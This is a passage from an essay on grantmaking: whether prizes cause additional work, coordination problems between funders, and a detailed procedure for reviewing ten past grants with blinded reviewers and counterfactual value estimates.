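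He also thought that a rule about additionality would make additionality harder to measure. Every winner would need a plausible story about how the prize had made the difference, and honest people would lose to better storytellers. He already disliked the social pressure to tell such stories.

The critic's worry about waste is still reasonable. Suppose a funder gives ten winners $10,000 each, and eight of them would have done the same work without the prize. The funder has paid $100,000 for two additional projects, or $50,000 each. If a $20,000 grant for each project would have produced the same work, the prizes cost two and a half times as much as the grants. Paying the other eight winners may have benefits, such as keeping them in the field or attracting newcomers, but the funder should try to find out whether it does.

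Another participant wanted a prize to select for both usefulness and additionality, but nobody could suggest a rule without bad side effects. This is hard partly because people easily confuse whether the prize caused the work with whether somebody else would soon have done it. The first depends on the winner's private plans, but outsiders can investigate the second by using the checklist for r to examine rivals, tools and commercial incentives. Funders can therefore give smaller prizes for easily replaced results without asking winners whether they needed the money.

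The funder can then measure how much work the prize as a whole led to that wouldn't have happened otherwise. After paying the winners, it could ask entrants anonymously what they would have done without the contest. Winners would have no reason to exaggerate, because their answers couldn't affect their own payment. The funder could instead offer the prize for only some topics, chosen at random, and compare the work on those topics with the work on the rest.

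A grant for future work is different, because a funder with limited money has to consider whether someone else will pay. If every funder does this, they may all wait for each other, which Manifund calls "funder chicken". One person who discussed Manifund's Timaeus calculation recalled that SFF grantmakers were less willing to support a project if they expected Coefficient Giving to fund it.

The same person proposed that a large funder should repay small funders who supported a project earlier. If a small funder gives a project $50,000 and Coefficient Giving later gives it $500,000, then $50,000 of the later grant would go back to the small funder. This would reward speed, the benefit Hoogland said Timaeus had gained. It would also reward small funders for guessing what Coefficient Giving likes, and give them nothing for good projects that Coefficient Giving overlooks. If half of their projects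 never win a larger grant, they will lose half their money in each round of grants.

### Reviewing ten past projects

A funder could do a useful review of ten finished grants in a few weeks. It should pick the ten at random from everything it funded in a given year, not from its best-known successes. Before looking at results, it should write down how far back and forward it will trace each project and what will count as uptake.

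One person, who won't rate the projects, should collect the evidence. They should start with documents from before the outcome was known, including the application, the reviewers' notes and any other funders' decisions, because nobody can adjust those afterwards. They should then look for signs of use, such as code that other groups run, repeated experiments and mentions in companies' safety reports. Some work never appears online, so the next step is to email each recipient and two people who used the result, and ask them all the same question about what they would have done without it. The collector can leave citations, awards and later grants until last.

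Three reviewers then read a short file on each project that leaves out the authors' names and employers, citation counts, prizes and later funding. They shouldn't see the funder's original rating or each other's estimates. In a small field they will recognise some of the work, so they should note when they think they know whose it is. If the recognised projects get much higher ratings, the funder should ask an outsider to look at those again.

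Funders should give reviewers each file in two parts. Reviewers first see only the application, and judge whether the project was worth funding and how much harm it might have done. They see the results only after recording that judgement. This doesn't remove hindsight bias entirely, because reviewers may remember what happened, but it makes them less likely to mistake a reckless plan for a careful one because it turned out well.

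To score the results, reviewers can choose one familiar project as a reference, give it 10 points and score the other nine against it. They should give a best guess and a range they think is 80% likely to contain the true value, and the scale must allow negative numbers. Separate estimates of the benefit and the chance that nobody else would have produced it are helpful. If the benefit is 20 to 60 points and that chance is 10% to 50%, the counterfactual value could be anywhere from 2 to 30. Reviewers can then see whether they disagree about usefulness or replaceability.

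Each reviewer should also compare a few pairs directly, to catch contradictions like 400 against 33. The three reviewers then discuss only the projects they disagree on most, and revise their estimates privately. The funder should also keep the original estimates and the reasons for any lone high one, because a median would hide it. Geometric means don't work when some values are negative, so the ordinary average is safer.

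The follow-up exercise on nine grants took roughly three to five hours of work per grant, so ten grants would take about 30 to 50 hours, plus time to collect evidence. After that, the funder should keep evaluating only the projects where more evidence could change a decision. For example, if it will renew any project that scores above 15, it can already decide on projects with ranges of 20 to 60 or −5 to 8, but not on one with a range of 2 to 30.

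Suppose ten more hours of reviewing the unsettled project would cost $1,000 and have a 10% chance of changing the decision, and that the better decision would be worth an extra $20,000. The expected gain is $2,000, so the review is worth doing. If the chance is only 2%, the expected gain is $400 and the reviewers should stop. Some projects will still have too little evidence for a useful range. The funder should record those as unknown, not as failures, and review them again in two years.
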